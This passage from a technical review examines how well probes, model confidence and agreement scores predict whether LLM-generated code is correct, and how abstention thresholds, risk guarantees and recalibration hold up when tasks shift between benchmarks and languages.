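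A set of directions can also control the verdict without predicting whether it is correct. At layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, copying the six numbers produced the intended answer in 91% to 95% of trials, but the value probe had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58. The probe predicted correctness better at two earlier layers, where copying worked only 54% to 64% of the time.

No verdict predictor transferred reliably between benchmarks, and several fell below chance. The models' own habits as judges suggest why. The published acceptance rates and accuracies for one partition imply the following:

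| Model and benchmark | "Yes" is right | "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 46% | 74% |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 89% | 27% |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 59% | 64% |

On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss rejects about half of its correct programs, so its "No" is usually wrong. A predictor that only ranked every "Yes" above every "No" would have an AUROC of about 0.81 there, close to the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench the same rule would score 0.475, and the transferred probe scored 0.478. The probe may have learned little more than this ranking, which works on LiveCodeBench but not on BigCodeBench.

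Trusting "Yes" over "No" gives gpt-oss an average AUROC of about 0.70 across Python, C++ and Java, at least as good as any trained predictor after the shift. Confidence and the value probe cannot use this rule because their verdict scores measure how firm an answer is, regardless of whether it is "Yes" or "No". For Qwen3-Coder, the best such rule across its three languages is trusting "No" over "Yes", but its AUROC of about 0.62 is still well below the value probe's 0.728.

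A signal fitted to one of the two targets can also end up tracking the other. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. Lu tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu fitted a direction on correct and incorrect answers in one subject, without using the model's opinions, and then applied it to the other. In all eight transfers, the direction tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers above the correct but rejected ones.

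If the same happens with code, a transferred "correctness" probe partly measures how the model would answer if asked whether its code is correct. Campos and colleagues did not run this test, but that explanation would fit their benchmark results, where the best transferred predictors performed about as well as the probability of "Yes".

### Agreement between hidden states

EigenScore is the only agreement signal in the comparison. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, designed it to detect wrong answers in question answering. For m sampled answers, it takes one hidden state from each and computes the m × m matrix C of their covariances. The score is

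E = (1/m) · log det(C + αI)

where α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. This equals the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, which is low when the states are alike. For two states that each have a variance of 1, and ignoring α, E is 0 if they are uncorrelated and −0.83 if their correlation is 0.9.

Each score applies to a whole problem rather than a single program, so Campos and colleagues used it to predict whether at least half of a problem's programs pass. For comparison, they averaged confidence over the same programs. The table gives the AUROC for both.

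| Tasks | Qwen3-Coder: EigenScore | Qwen3-Coder: confidence | gpt-oss: EigenScore | gpt-oss: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.504 | 0.877 | 0.660 | 0.698 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.518 | 0.678 |
| Python, C++ and Java | 0.528 | 0.774 | 0.586 | 0.623 |

Like confidence, EigenScore isn't fitted to labeled examples, so it has no learned fit that a shift could undermine. But for each model, it performed close to chance on one of the two benchmarks, and confidence was never significantly worse than EigenScore.

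The implementation may partly explain this result. Chen and colleagues read a middle layer and sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and their answers were short. Campos and colleagues read the last layer at the last token of each response and sampled at a temperature of 1. The end of a long response to a programming task may reveal little about what the program does.

The result also doesn't cover all agreement methods, because the comparison includes none that run the programs, such as the distance score from *Using Semantic Distance*. Nobody has yet tested such a score against probes and confidence on the same programs and shifts.

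### Problem or program?

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average,

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

where λ is the share of passing–failing pairs in which both programs answer the same problem. Qwen3-Coder's Python set has 1,423 programs for 178 problems, which makes λ less than 1%. More than 99% of the pooled AUROC therefore comes from comparing programs for different problems, where it is enough to recognise the harder one. Bulut gives a stark example from mathematics. A reconstruction of a published predictor, which reads the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 and a within-problem AUROC of 0.496.

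The within-problem figures for code are also low. Under language shift, every predictor of program correctness scored between 0.58 and 0.64 within problems for both models, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled. Qwen3-Coder's best within-problem predictor was plain confidence, at 0.629. The trained predictors for gpt-oss had reached 0.69 to 0.78 in distribution, but they lost that advantage when the language changed. On verdicts, all three trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder also scored only about 0.62 within problems, so the value probe's lead came from identifying problems on which the model judges badly.

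A score with a low within-problem AUROC may still use information about the program, since that information also helps in comparisons between problems. A probe given only the prompt tests this more directly. In distribution, it matched the judging-pass probe for Qwen3-Coder but not for gpt-oss. Under language shift, it scored slightly lower than the judging-pass probe for both models, at 0.755 against 0.779 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.669 against 0.704 for gpt-oss.

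These experiments also show roughly how noisy the measurements are. A score based only on the prompt is the same for every program that answers it, so its within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5. The published values range from 0.478 to 0.531, probably because tiny numerical differences break the ties. The judging-pass probe's in-distribution score of 0.553 for Qwen3-Coder is therefore barely distinguishable from chance.

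In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) also predicted success on LiveCodeBench before generation. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B attempted 444 tasks once each, and a probe on the last prompt token predicted the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from every number in the hidden state lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842.

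The probe clearly uses more than length, but it could still be using other features of the problem, such as its topic or how long a solution it needs. Di Cicco capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be programs cut off before they were finished.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared such a probe with a stronger baseline, a linear model that uses only which words appear in the description. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe predicted whether any of five attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the word baseline and 0.61 for length. Most of the signal was therefore available from the problem's vocabulary. Contest problems and library tasks use different vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect this part of the signal to survive a change of benchmark. Neither study tested a shift to another benchmark or language.

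Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b, in line with the 0.720 that Campos and colleagues found. The model reasons at length before it answers, so its success may depend more on how a particular attempt goes. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high on maths problems, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%.

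### Which problems to check, and which program to keep

A score that mostly identifies hard problems can still help people choose what to test when only some of the code can be tested. For that purpose, Campos and colleagues recommend confidence as a strong starting point in a new language, because it needs no labels.

When choosing among programs for one problem, only the within-problem ranking matters. Ranking with a within-problem AUROC of 0.62 would help somewhat, but it would be far from a substitute for running tests. Assuming roughly normal scores, if five of ten programs are correct, the top-scored program would be correct about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If only one of the ten is correct, that program would rank first about 18% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

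Coding agents have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) examined 3,492 attempts by seven models at the 500 repository issues of SWE-bench Verified. Their predictors used the text of an unfinished attempt, including the agent's reasoning and commands, to estimate whether it would fail. After 20 steps, the pooled AUROC was 0.62 to 0.63. A score that only counted how many of 16 other models had failed the issue reached 0.92.

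Each model tried each issue once, so the within-issue comparisons are between different models. The predictors scored about 0.60 on these comparisons, while each model's overall failure rate alone scored 0.72. When a weaker model had solved an issue that a stronger one failed, the predictors usually ranked the two attempts in the wrong order. Adding the predictors' scores to issue difficulty and model identity produced a change in pooled AUROC that was statistically equivalent to zero.

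Differences between issues leave much of the variation in outcomes unexplained, so a better signal would have plenty to detect. In a separate set of repeated attempts by two older Llama models, differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. A retry can fix a failure that varies from run to run, but an alarm that tracks difficulty goes off mainly on issues where the next attempt will probably fail too. Shi and Assunção cite an earlier system, Fail-Fast, that restarted an agent from scratch whenever its predictor raised an alarm. This increased the share of solved issues by only 0.2 percentage points.

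## What happens to an abstention rule when the tasks change?

A system that acts on a score needs a rule for when to accept a program. The simplest rule weighs the value of a correct program against the cost of a wrong one. Suppose a correct program brings a benefit b, a wrong one costs c, and withholding a program brings nothing. Accepting a program that has probability p of being correct is then worth, on average,

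p·b − (1 − p)·c,

which is positive when

p > c / (c + b).

Let b be the benefit of accepting a correct program and c the loss from accepting a wrong one. If c is four times b, the system should accept only programs with more than an 80% chance of being correct. If c equals b, the threshold is 50%. When abstaining also causes a loss k, for example because a person then has to write the code, the threshold falls to (c − k) / (c + b).

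This rule compares p with a fixed number, so it works only if the scores are calibrated. If the earlier correction for Qwen3-Coder's lower pass rate in C++ holds, a score of 0.80 that was right for Python corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 in C++. If the system gains 1 from accepting a correct program and loses 4 from accepting a wrong one, it would break even at a probability of 0.80. At 0.64, it loses about 0.8 on average for each program it accepts.

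An abstention rule with a fixed coverage target needs only a good ranking. If a team has time to check 70 of every 100 programs by hand, the system must accept the other 30, and it chooses them only by the order of their scores. Any recalibration that keeps the order selects the same 30. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about classifiers in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* In their tests on images, temperature scaling improved calibration considerably but barely changed the accuracy of the accepted answers at a given coverage. The system still has to set its cut-off using the scores of the target programs.

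### One threshold at two pass rates

Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues judge thresholds by these two shares, and they report almost exactly this pair for gpt-oss-20b combined with Qwen3-Coder-30B on contest problems. If the pass rate is r, the selective risk is

risk = 0.05·(1 − r) / (0.05·(1 − r) + 0.60·r).

The table applies this to the pass rates Campos and colleagues measured for Qwen3-Coder, 41.7% in Python and 24.0% in C++. The acceptance shares are hypothetical. The last row assumes the threshold also lets through more of the wrong programs. The last column uses a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 4.

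| Tasks | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Net value per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60% | 5% | 27.9% | 10.4% | +13.4 |
| C++, same shares | 60% | 5% | 18.2% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| C++, weaker filter | 60% | 15% | 25.8% | 44.2% | −31.2 |

The risk doubles between the first two rows, even though the ranking is equally good. The system still accepts 5% of wrong programs, but there are now more wrong programs and fewer correct ones. To return to a risk of 10.4% while still accepting 60% of correct programs, the system could accept only 2.2% of the wrong ones.

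In the last row, the risk is more than four times its value in Python, but coverage is only two points lower. An operator who monitored only coverage would see little reason for concern. The ranking wouldn't look alarming either. If the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.82, which is still higher than any transferred predictor of program correctness reached in the language comparison by Campos and colleagues.

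Holding coverage constant doesn't solve the problem. If the system lowered its threshold to keep accepting 27.9% of programs in C++, with the ranking unchanged, about 34% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

Qwen3-Coder's own verdict is a less hypothetical example, because the model approves a smaller share of correct programs in C++ than in Python. By the same arithmetic, a system that accepted every approved program would have a selective risk of about 33% in Python and 60% in C++.

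Rabanser and Papernot compare a real system that abstains with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. At each level of coverage, they bound the difference in accuracy by a sum of terms for label noise, the limits of the model, ranking errors, sampling error, imperfect training and distribution shift. They bound the shift term by the largest difference between the training and test averages of any function in a chosen class.

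Under that bound, a larger shift can do more damage, but the bound doesn't give a usable forecast of the risk on new programming tasks, because computing it would require data from those tasks and a choice of functions to compare. The experiments on shift also use only images and synthetic points. Accuracy fell further below the oracle's as photographs became more corrupted, and when tissue scans came from a different hospital.

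When the pass rate changes on new tasks, a larger ranking term in Rabanser and Papernot's breakdown does not prove that the scores order programs any worse. In the first two rows of the table, the oracle would accept only correct programs, so the system's shortfall grows from 10.4 to 20.9 points. The ranking term accounts for the whole increase because it measures accuracy among the accepted answers.

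### Guarantees from a calibration set

Statistical methods can choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the risk, without assuming anything about how the scores behave. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure. For abstention, it works like this:

1. Choose a limit α for the selective risk and a probability δ of exceeding it, and collect a calibration set of programs with known test results.
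2. List candidate thresholds λ₁, …, λ_N.
3. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its true selective risk R(λ) is above α. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few wrong programs among those accepted if the risk were exactly α.
4. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires a p-value of at most δ/N.

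If Λ is the set of thresholds that remain, the guarantee is

P( R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of possible calibration sets yield only thresholds with a true selective risk of 15% or less. The user can choose whichever of these thresholds accepts the most programs. If no candidate passes, Λ is empty and the system has to withhold every program.

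For example, a threshold might accept 280 of the 1,000 Python programs in a calibration set, and 29 of those 280 might be wrong. If the true risk were 15%, the chance of 29 or fewer errors would be about 0.015. This is below 0.1, so the threshold passes if it is the only candidate. With 100 candidates, Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value of at most 0.001, so the same threshold fails.

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strict to lenient, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 0.1. A very strict threshold may still fail because it accepts too few programs; at these settings, even an error-free sample needs at least 15 accepted programs to pass. The procedure doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, which suits code, since OpenCoder's most confident programs on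 MBPP+ were no better than its average ones.

The proof assumes that the calibration tasks and the later tasks come from the same distribution. Step 3 relies on this because its binomial calculation treats each accepted calibration program as an independent draw with the same chance of being wrong as a program the system accepts later. The distribution can have any shape, which is what "distribution-free" means, but it must not change. In the example, the threshold's 15% limit on risk is valid for Python. If the system moves to C++ and the acceptance shares stay the same, the risk is 20.9%, and no one could have detected this from the Python data.

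Independence can fail even without a shift if the calibration set contains several programs for the same problem. Sampling one program per problem avoids this. The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted programs, so a system with an overall risk of 15% may have almost no errors on string functions and many on date arithmetic.

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, built a rule of this kind for generated code. They score each program by its average log token probability and label the calibration programs by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds many varied inputs to a reference solution and records the outputs as tests. They count a program as correct if, with high confidence, it passes at least 65% of such tests. The ordinary failure rates they also report are similar to those under this seemingly lenient criterion.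 The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Limit on the error rate | Error rate without abstention | Error rate with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

On HumanEval, the programs met the limit without any abstention, but the rule still withheld five out of six. The benchmark has at most 164 problems, too few for the method to establish that a more generous threshold is safe. A guarantee from a small calibration set can therefore require withholding most of the useful output.

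Results on two collections of coding problems, APPS and Mercury, show what could happen under a shift. With the same 30% limit, the rule accepts nearly every program on Mercury but only a third on APPS. If a threshold calibrated on Mercury also accepted nearly every program on APPS, about 43% of the accepted programs would be wrong. Jeong and colleagues calibrate and test on random splits of the same dataset, and they name the assumption of a single distribution as a limitation.

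### Refusing a whole task

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, apply Learn then Test to whole tasks instead of single programs. Their system, CodeRefuser, should refuse a task if the model is unlikely to solve it in k attempts. If c of n sampled programs are correct, the chance that k randomly chosen ones are all wrong is

H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

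where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. In the main experiments k is 3, and the system should refuse a task when H@3 is above 0.2. A task on which only 42% of the programs are correct stays within this limit, so the user may still have to find the correct program among several wrong ones.

Computing the true H@3 requires proper tests, which a new task doesn't have, so CodeRefuser measures agreement among programs instead. It samples 64 programs, has the model write 64 test cases, and groups the programs by their outputs. One version accepts the task if some group contains a large enough share of the programs, and another accepts it if the semantic entropy is low enough.

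Invalid test inputs can create false disagreement between programs. If a task asks for the nth Fibonacci number and a test uses a negative n, one correct program may raise an error while another returns 0. CodeRefuser drops tests on which many programs crash and some of the tests on which outputs vary most. Calibration sets this filter's cut-offs together with the acceptance threshold.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than a limit on selective risk because it bounds the average of H@3 over all tasks, counting every refused task as zero. If the system refuses 30% of tasks, a limit of 0.2 allows an average H@3 of 0.29 among those it accepts. If it refuses 80%, it can't exceed the limit even if it fails every task it accepts. This matters when comparing CodeRefuser with perplexity, a score computed from token probabilities. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CodeRefuser met the limit by refusing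 about 30% of tasks, while perplexity needed to refuse over 80%. Zhou and colleagues also state the guarantee for each individual task, but Learn then Test bounds only an average.

To test CodeRefuser under distribution shift, the researchers calibrated it on MBPP and applied it to HumanEval. The table gives the precision of the refusals, the percentage that were correct. The first figure in each cell is for calibration on HumanEval and the second is for calibration on MBPP.

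| Model | Share of programs in a group | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0 → 66.7 | 63.6 → 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.3 → 40.6 | 47.4 → 39.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 91.7 → 91.5 | 91.7 → 80.3 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61.4 → 72.1 | 62.7 → 68.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance did not decline significantly. That is fair on average for the entropy version, but with the other version, Qwen2.5-Coder's precision fell by almost half. This drop is based on small samples. The transferred result is consistent with 13 correct refusals out of 32, and the comparison figure comes from only about 66 held-out problems. Neither the drop nor WizardCoder's gains are strong evidence about the effect of the shift.

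The shift is also mild. Both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained Python functions, and for at least one model they are about equally hard. Some of the competing methods refused nearly every task, so their precision is roughly the share of tasks that should have been refused. For DeepSeek-Coder, that share was 36% on both benchmarks. Its pass rate therefore stayed almost the same, whereas in the worked example a change in pass rate doubled the risk. A move from MBPP+ to BigCodeBench, where OpenCoder's pass rate is only a third as high, would be a much harder test.

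Precision is a poor measure when the new tasks are harder, because refusals are more often right when more tasks deserve refusal. For CodeLlama, about 57% of MBPP tasks and 72% of HumanEval tasks deserved refusal, so high precision is easier to reach on HumanEval. Zhou and colleagues also plot the distribution of the risk after calibration on MBPP, and most tasks stay below the limit. But this risk again counts refusals as zero, so the plot doesn't show the failure rate among accepted tasks.

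### Returning part of a program

A system can also withhold only the doubtful part of a program. If a function's only fault is a wrong comparison, the system could return the function with a hole in place of the comparison. This partial program represents every complete program that can be made by filling its holes. The guarantee is then that this set contains a correct program.

*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (2023), by Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, introduced this approach. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If C(x) is the set of programs for task x and y is the reference solution, the method ensures that

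P( P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new tasks and the outer one is over the calibration set. This result requires the sets for different thresholds to be nested, which limits the holes the method can make. The method also looks for one particular solution, although most tasks have many.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions with a method called RisCoSet. The method keeps as many nodes of the program's syntax tree as it can while the sum of −log p over the kept nodes stays within a budget λ, where p is the probability the model gave to each node. By default it can remove only one branch. The Learn then Test procedure selects the largest budget that meets the risk limit. During calibration, RisCoSet samples 20 more programs per task and runs the tests, so a partial program counts as a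 success if it can be completed to any of the correct programs found.

In tests with two code models of about 33 billion parameters and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, RisCoSet removed up to 24.5% less code than the best competing method at the same risk. On MBPP with a risk limit of 10%, it still removed 82% of the syntax tree on average, and 88% with Bonferroni's correction. The sets of possible completions contained a correct program 92% of the time, but that is easy to achieve with so little code left, since a program consisting of one large hole can be completed to anything.

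Xu and colleagues also tried labelling some confident calibration programs correct without testing them, which weakens the guarantee. When they allowed up to 20% of the labels to be wrong, the method removed only 28% of the tree, and the sets contained a correct program 74% of the time. A user would then receive most of the program, but in about a quarter of cases no way of filling the hole would match a known correct solution.

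RisCoSet's guarantee has the same weakness as the others because its p-values also assume that calibration and test tasks come from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues randomly split each of three benchmarks in half 100 times, which satisfies this assumption by construction. On harder tasks, the model could make errors in parts of the program that the calibrated budget keeps.

### Training the model to abstain

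All of these rules filter the model's output without changing the model. A developer can instead train the model to say "I don't know". In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, models whose prompts merely permitted abstention still tended to answer incorrectly. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares trained abstention with thresholds at the same coverage. The comparison would mean little if coverage differed, because any model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions.

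Training can lower the risk by making answers better or by making abstentions better aimed. To separate these effects, let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and κ the coverage. The selective risk is then

risk = r₀/κ − G_ans − ((1 − κ)/κ) · G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. Of the 70 answers that remain, 16 are wrong, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects five of those 16, the risk falls to 16%, although the choice of what to withhold has not improved.

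Zhang and colleagues found mostly this second kind of gain in TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value in between for abstaining. Of the questions TruthRL abstained on, the original model would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for one on token probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

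They therefore trained models only to answer correctly and then added a threshold on a hidden-state probe. At matched coverage, this combination had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. It beat two other forms of abstention training by 8.1 and 9.4 points. The advantage over TruthRL is small and inconsistent, but an operator can move the threshold when errors become more or less serious. Changing TruthRL's reward hardly affected its coverage, which differed by less than five percentage points across three separately trained versions in eight of nine settings.

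None of this evidence involves code. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and answer factual questions from three public collections, and each was tested on the same collection it was trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether training a model to abstain holds up better than a threshold when the tasks change.

One result suggests that keeping the same threshold after the model changes can be risky. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama 3.1. The probe was less affected, but Zhang and colleagues refitted it to each trained model using labelled answers.

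## Can an estimate be repaired for new tasks?

Most repairs change the probability attached to a score and leave the order of the scores alone. Platt scaling, for instance, turns a score s, here in log-odds, into

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

Temperature scaling adjusts only a, and the correction for a new pass rate adjusts only b. As long as a is positive, rescaling changes neither the ranking of the programs nor the AUROC, so it can't restore a ranking that the shift has destroyed. With Gros and Devanbu's probes on single lines of code, rescaling with labels from the new dataset made the probabilities useful where the ranking had survived, but no better than the constant forecast where it had not.

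| Remedy | Needed from the target tasks | What it can correct | Tested under a shift on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on source tasks | Nothing | Overconfidence of the same size as on the source | Images, text, ad clicks, code tokens |
| Calibration on corrupted data | Nothing, or unlabelled examples | Overconfidence that grows with difficulty | Images |
| New pass rate | Unlabelled examples or a few labels | An equal shift of all scores in log-odds | Code, in a rough check |
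| Reweighting | Unlabelled examples | A new mix of familiar tasks | Tabular data, images |
| Refitting the rescaling | Labels | The scale of the scores | Text, lines of code |
| Multicalibration | The group of each task | A new mix of known groups | Nothing yet |

### With nothing from the new tasks

Ovadia and colleagues fitted a temperature on unaltered data and then distorted the test data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as adding blur or noise, each at five strengths. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each test set, followed by the upper quartile.

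| Data | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.037, 0.110 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.032, 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | 0.097, 0.135 | 0.113, 0.149 | 0.100, 0.141 |

On photographs, temperature scaling still improved calibration, but predictions became much less well calibrated as the distortions grew. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse, and the ensemble didn't improve it. In a small test on newsgroup posts, only the ensemble consistently gave lower confidence to posts on topics absent from the training data.

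The advantage of ensembles may not carry over to code. When Li and colleagues used CodeLlama to predict tokens and method names, temperature scaling reduced the ECE more than an ensemble did.

A second approach calibrates on artificially shifted data. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, pixelated their calibration images at five strengths and fitted one temperature to the original and pixelated images together. This worked well when the test images had other artificial distortions. On a real change of style, from photographs to black-and-white sketches, it reduced the ECE only slightly, from 0.161 with ordinary temperature scaling to 0.159.

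Programming tasks have no obvious equivalent of pixelation. Pixelating a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but deleting a sentence from a task description can change which programs are correct. Damaging the programs instead has worked poorly. The directions that Ribeiro and colleagues fitted on programs with one injected fault did worse than guessing on BigCodeBench, although that test measured ranking and doesn't rule out a use in calibration.

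### With unlabelled tasks

Salvador and colleagues' other method uses unlabelled target images to choose how much corruption to assume. It fits a separate temperature to a calibration set at each strength of pixelation. It then computes the classifier's average confidence on the target images and uses the temperature from the calibration set with the closest average. About 100 target images are enough. On the sketches, this lowered the ECE to 0.107. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, the average ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.139 of ordinary temperature scaling.

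This method works only if confidence falls when accuracy falls, and for code it often doesn't. GPT-3.5's average token probability, for example, hardly changed between tasks with very different pass rates, so matching on it would have selected nearly the same temperature for all of them.

Unlabelled programs can also give an estimate of the new pass rate r, which the log-odds correction requires. Suppose a model approves a share u of its correct programs and a share v of its wrong ones on the source tasks. If both shares stay the same on the target tasks, the overall share it approves there is q = u·r + v·(1 − r), which gives

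r = (q − v) / (u − v).

Qwen3-Coder's verdicts show how this can go wrong. In Python, the model approves about 72% of its correct programs and 25% of its wrong ones. In C++, it approves about 32% of all programs. From these figures, the formula estimates a C++ pass rate of about 14%. The true rate is 24%, and the estimate is too low because the model also approves a smaller share of correct programs in C++ than in Python. Adjusting with this estimate would lower a Python score of 0.70 to 0.35, instead of the 0.51 that the true pass rate gives.

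*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) recalibrates one model against a better-calibrated reference model, such as its version from before instruction tuning. The method still requires knowing which model is better calibrated. If prior knowledge isn't enough, a labelled sample can show this, but in one case it took about 750 questions. The experiments use multiple-choice questions, and the method hasn't been shown to work for code.

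### Reweighting the calibration set

If the target tasks contain more of some kind of task than the source tasks do, a system can count those tasks more heavily when it calibrates. The right weight for an example x is the density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applied these weights to conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each prediction. The ordinary version measures the errors on a calibration set and makes the interval wide enough to contain 90% of them, while the weighted version uses 90% of their total weight. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the weights are exact, at least 90% of new intervals contain the true value on average.

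Their test used 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five features. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, exact weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. To estimate the weights, the team trained a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no outcome labels. If the classifier gives an input x the probability c(x) of coming from the target, then c(x) / (1 − c(x)) is proportional to the density ratio.

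The same weights can extend the abstention guarantees, and *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses a weighted version of Learn then Test. But weighting uses up data. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration tasks involve software libraries, but half of the target tasks do. Each library task gets a weight of 10 and each other task about 0.53, so the 1,000 weighted tasks provide as much information as about 190 unweighted tasks. The loss can be greater for guarantees that depend on the largest weight. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage*, the largest weight is 21, which weakens such a guarantee as much as making the calibration set 21 times smaller would, although by the example's figures fewer than one input in a thousand has that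 weight.

The method requires that only the inputs change between source and target, which holds for programs when the tests are deterministic. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of target task must also occur in the source, and this condition is harder to meet. A classifier that sees the full text can easily distinguish LiveCodeBench from BigCodeBench by prompt format alone, and Python from C++ by syntax. It would assign source programs almost no probability of coming from the target, and the few it misclassified would get nearly all the weight. Even with five features, one of the classifiers for the aerofoils made completely certain predictions in about 2% of cases, which made the weights infinite until the team capped them.

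A system could instead compute the ratio from a few summaries, such as prompt length and the confidence score. This would keep the weights manageable, but the guarantee would no longer hold if the pass rate at a given score and length differed between the source and target tasks. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a safer case, in which one simple variable drives the whole shift. If a team's tasks change only in their mix of known categories, each weight is the category's new share divided by its old share. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift, with weights based on outcomes instead of inputs. For code, those weights would again require the pass rate on the new tasks.

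Results on images suggest that large shifts are an obstacle. Salvador and colleagues tested two calibration methods based on density ratios. On the sketches, these methods had ECEs of 0.388 and 0.522, far worse than the 0.223 without calibration. On Office-Home, one had the lowest average ECE of all six methods, at 0.113. The Office-Home classifiers had trained on unlabelled target images, which probably made them represent source and target images more similarly.

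### How many labels are enough?

The simplest use of labels is to measure the pass rate on the new tasks. With n independent tasks and a pass rate of r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 tasks and 3.5 for 200.

This error carries over to the corrected scores. If a team measures Qwen3-Coder's 24% pass rate in C++ on 50 tasks, the standard error is 6 points. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would correct the Python score of 0.70 to 0.42 or 0.58. Fifty labels are therefore enough to notice a large drop but not to set a precise threshold.

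Refitting both a and b takes few labels in other fields. In *MedJev* (2026), which tests medical predictions, Platt scaling with 50 labelled cases cut the ECE for deaths in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03 and left the ranking unchanged. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares methods on Laya, a model that outputs decisions of fixed types. Within each group of similar decisions, a temperature was almost fully fitted after a few dozen labels. Platt scaling did better from 40 labels on, and with 320 it reached an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for the temperature. More flexible methods needed more labels to reach the same modest improvement. The temperature took 10, Platt scaling 20, and isotonic regression 80.

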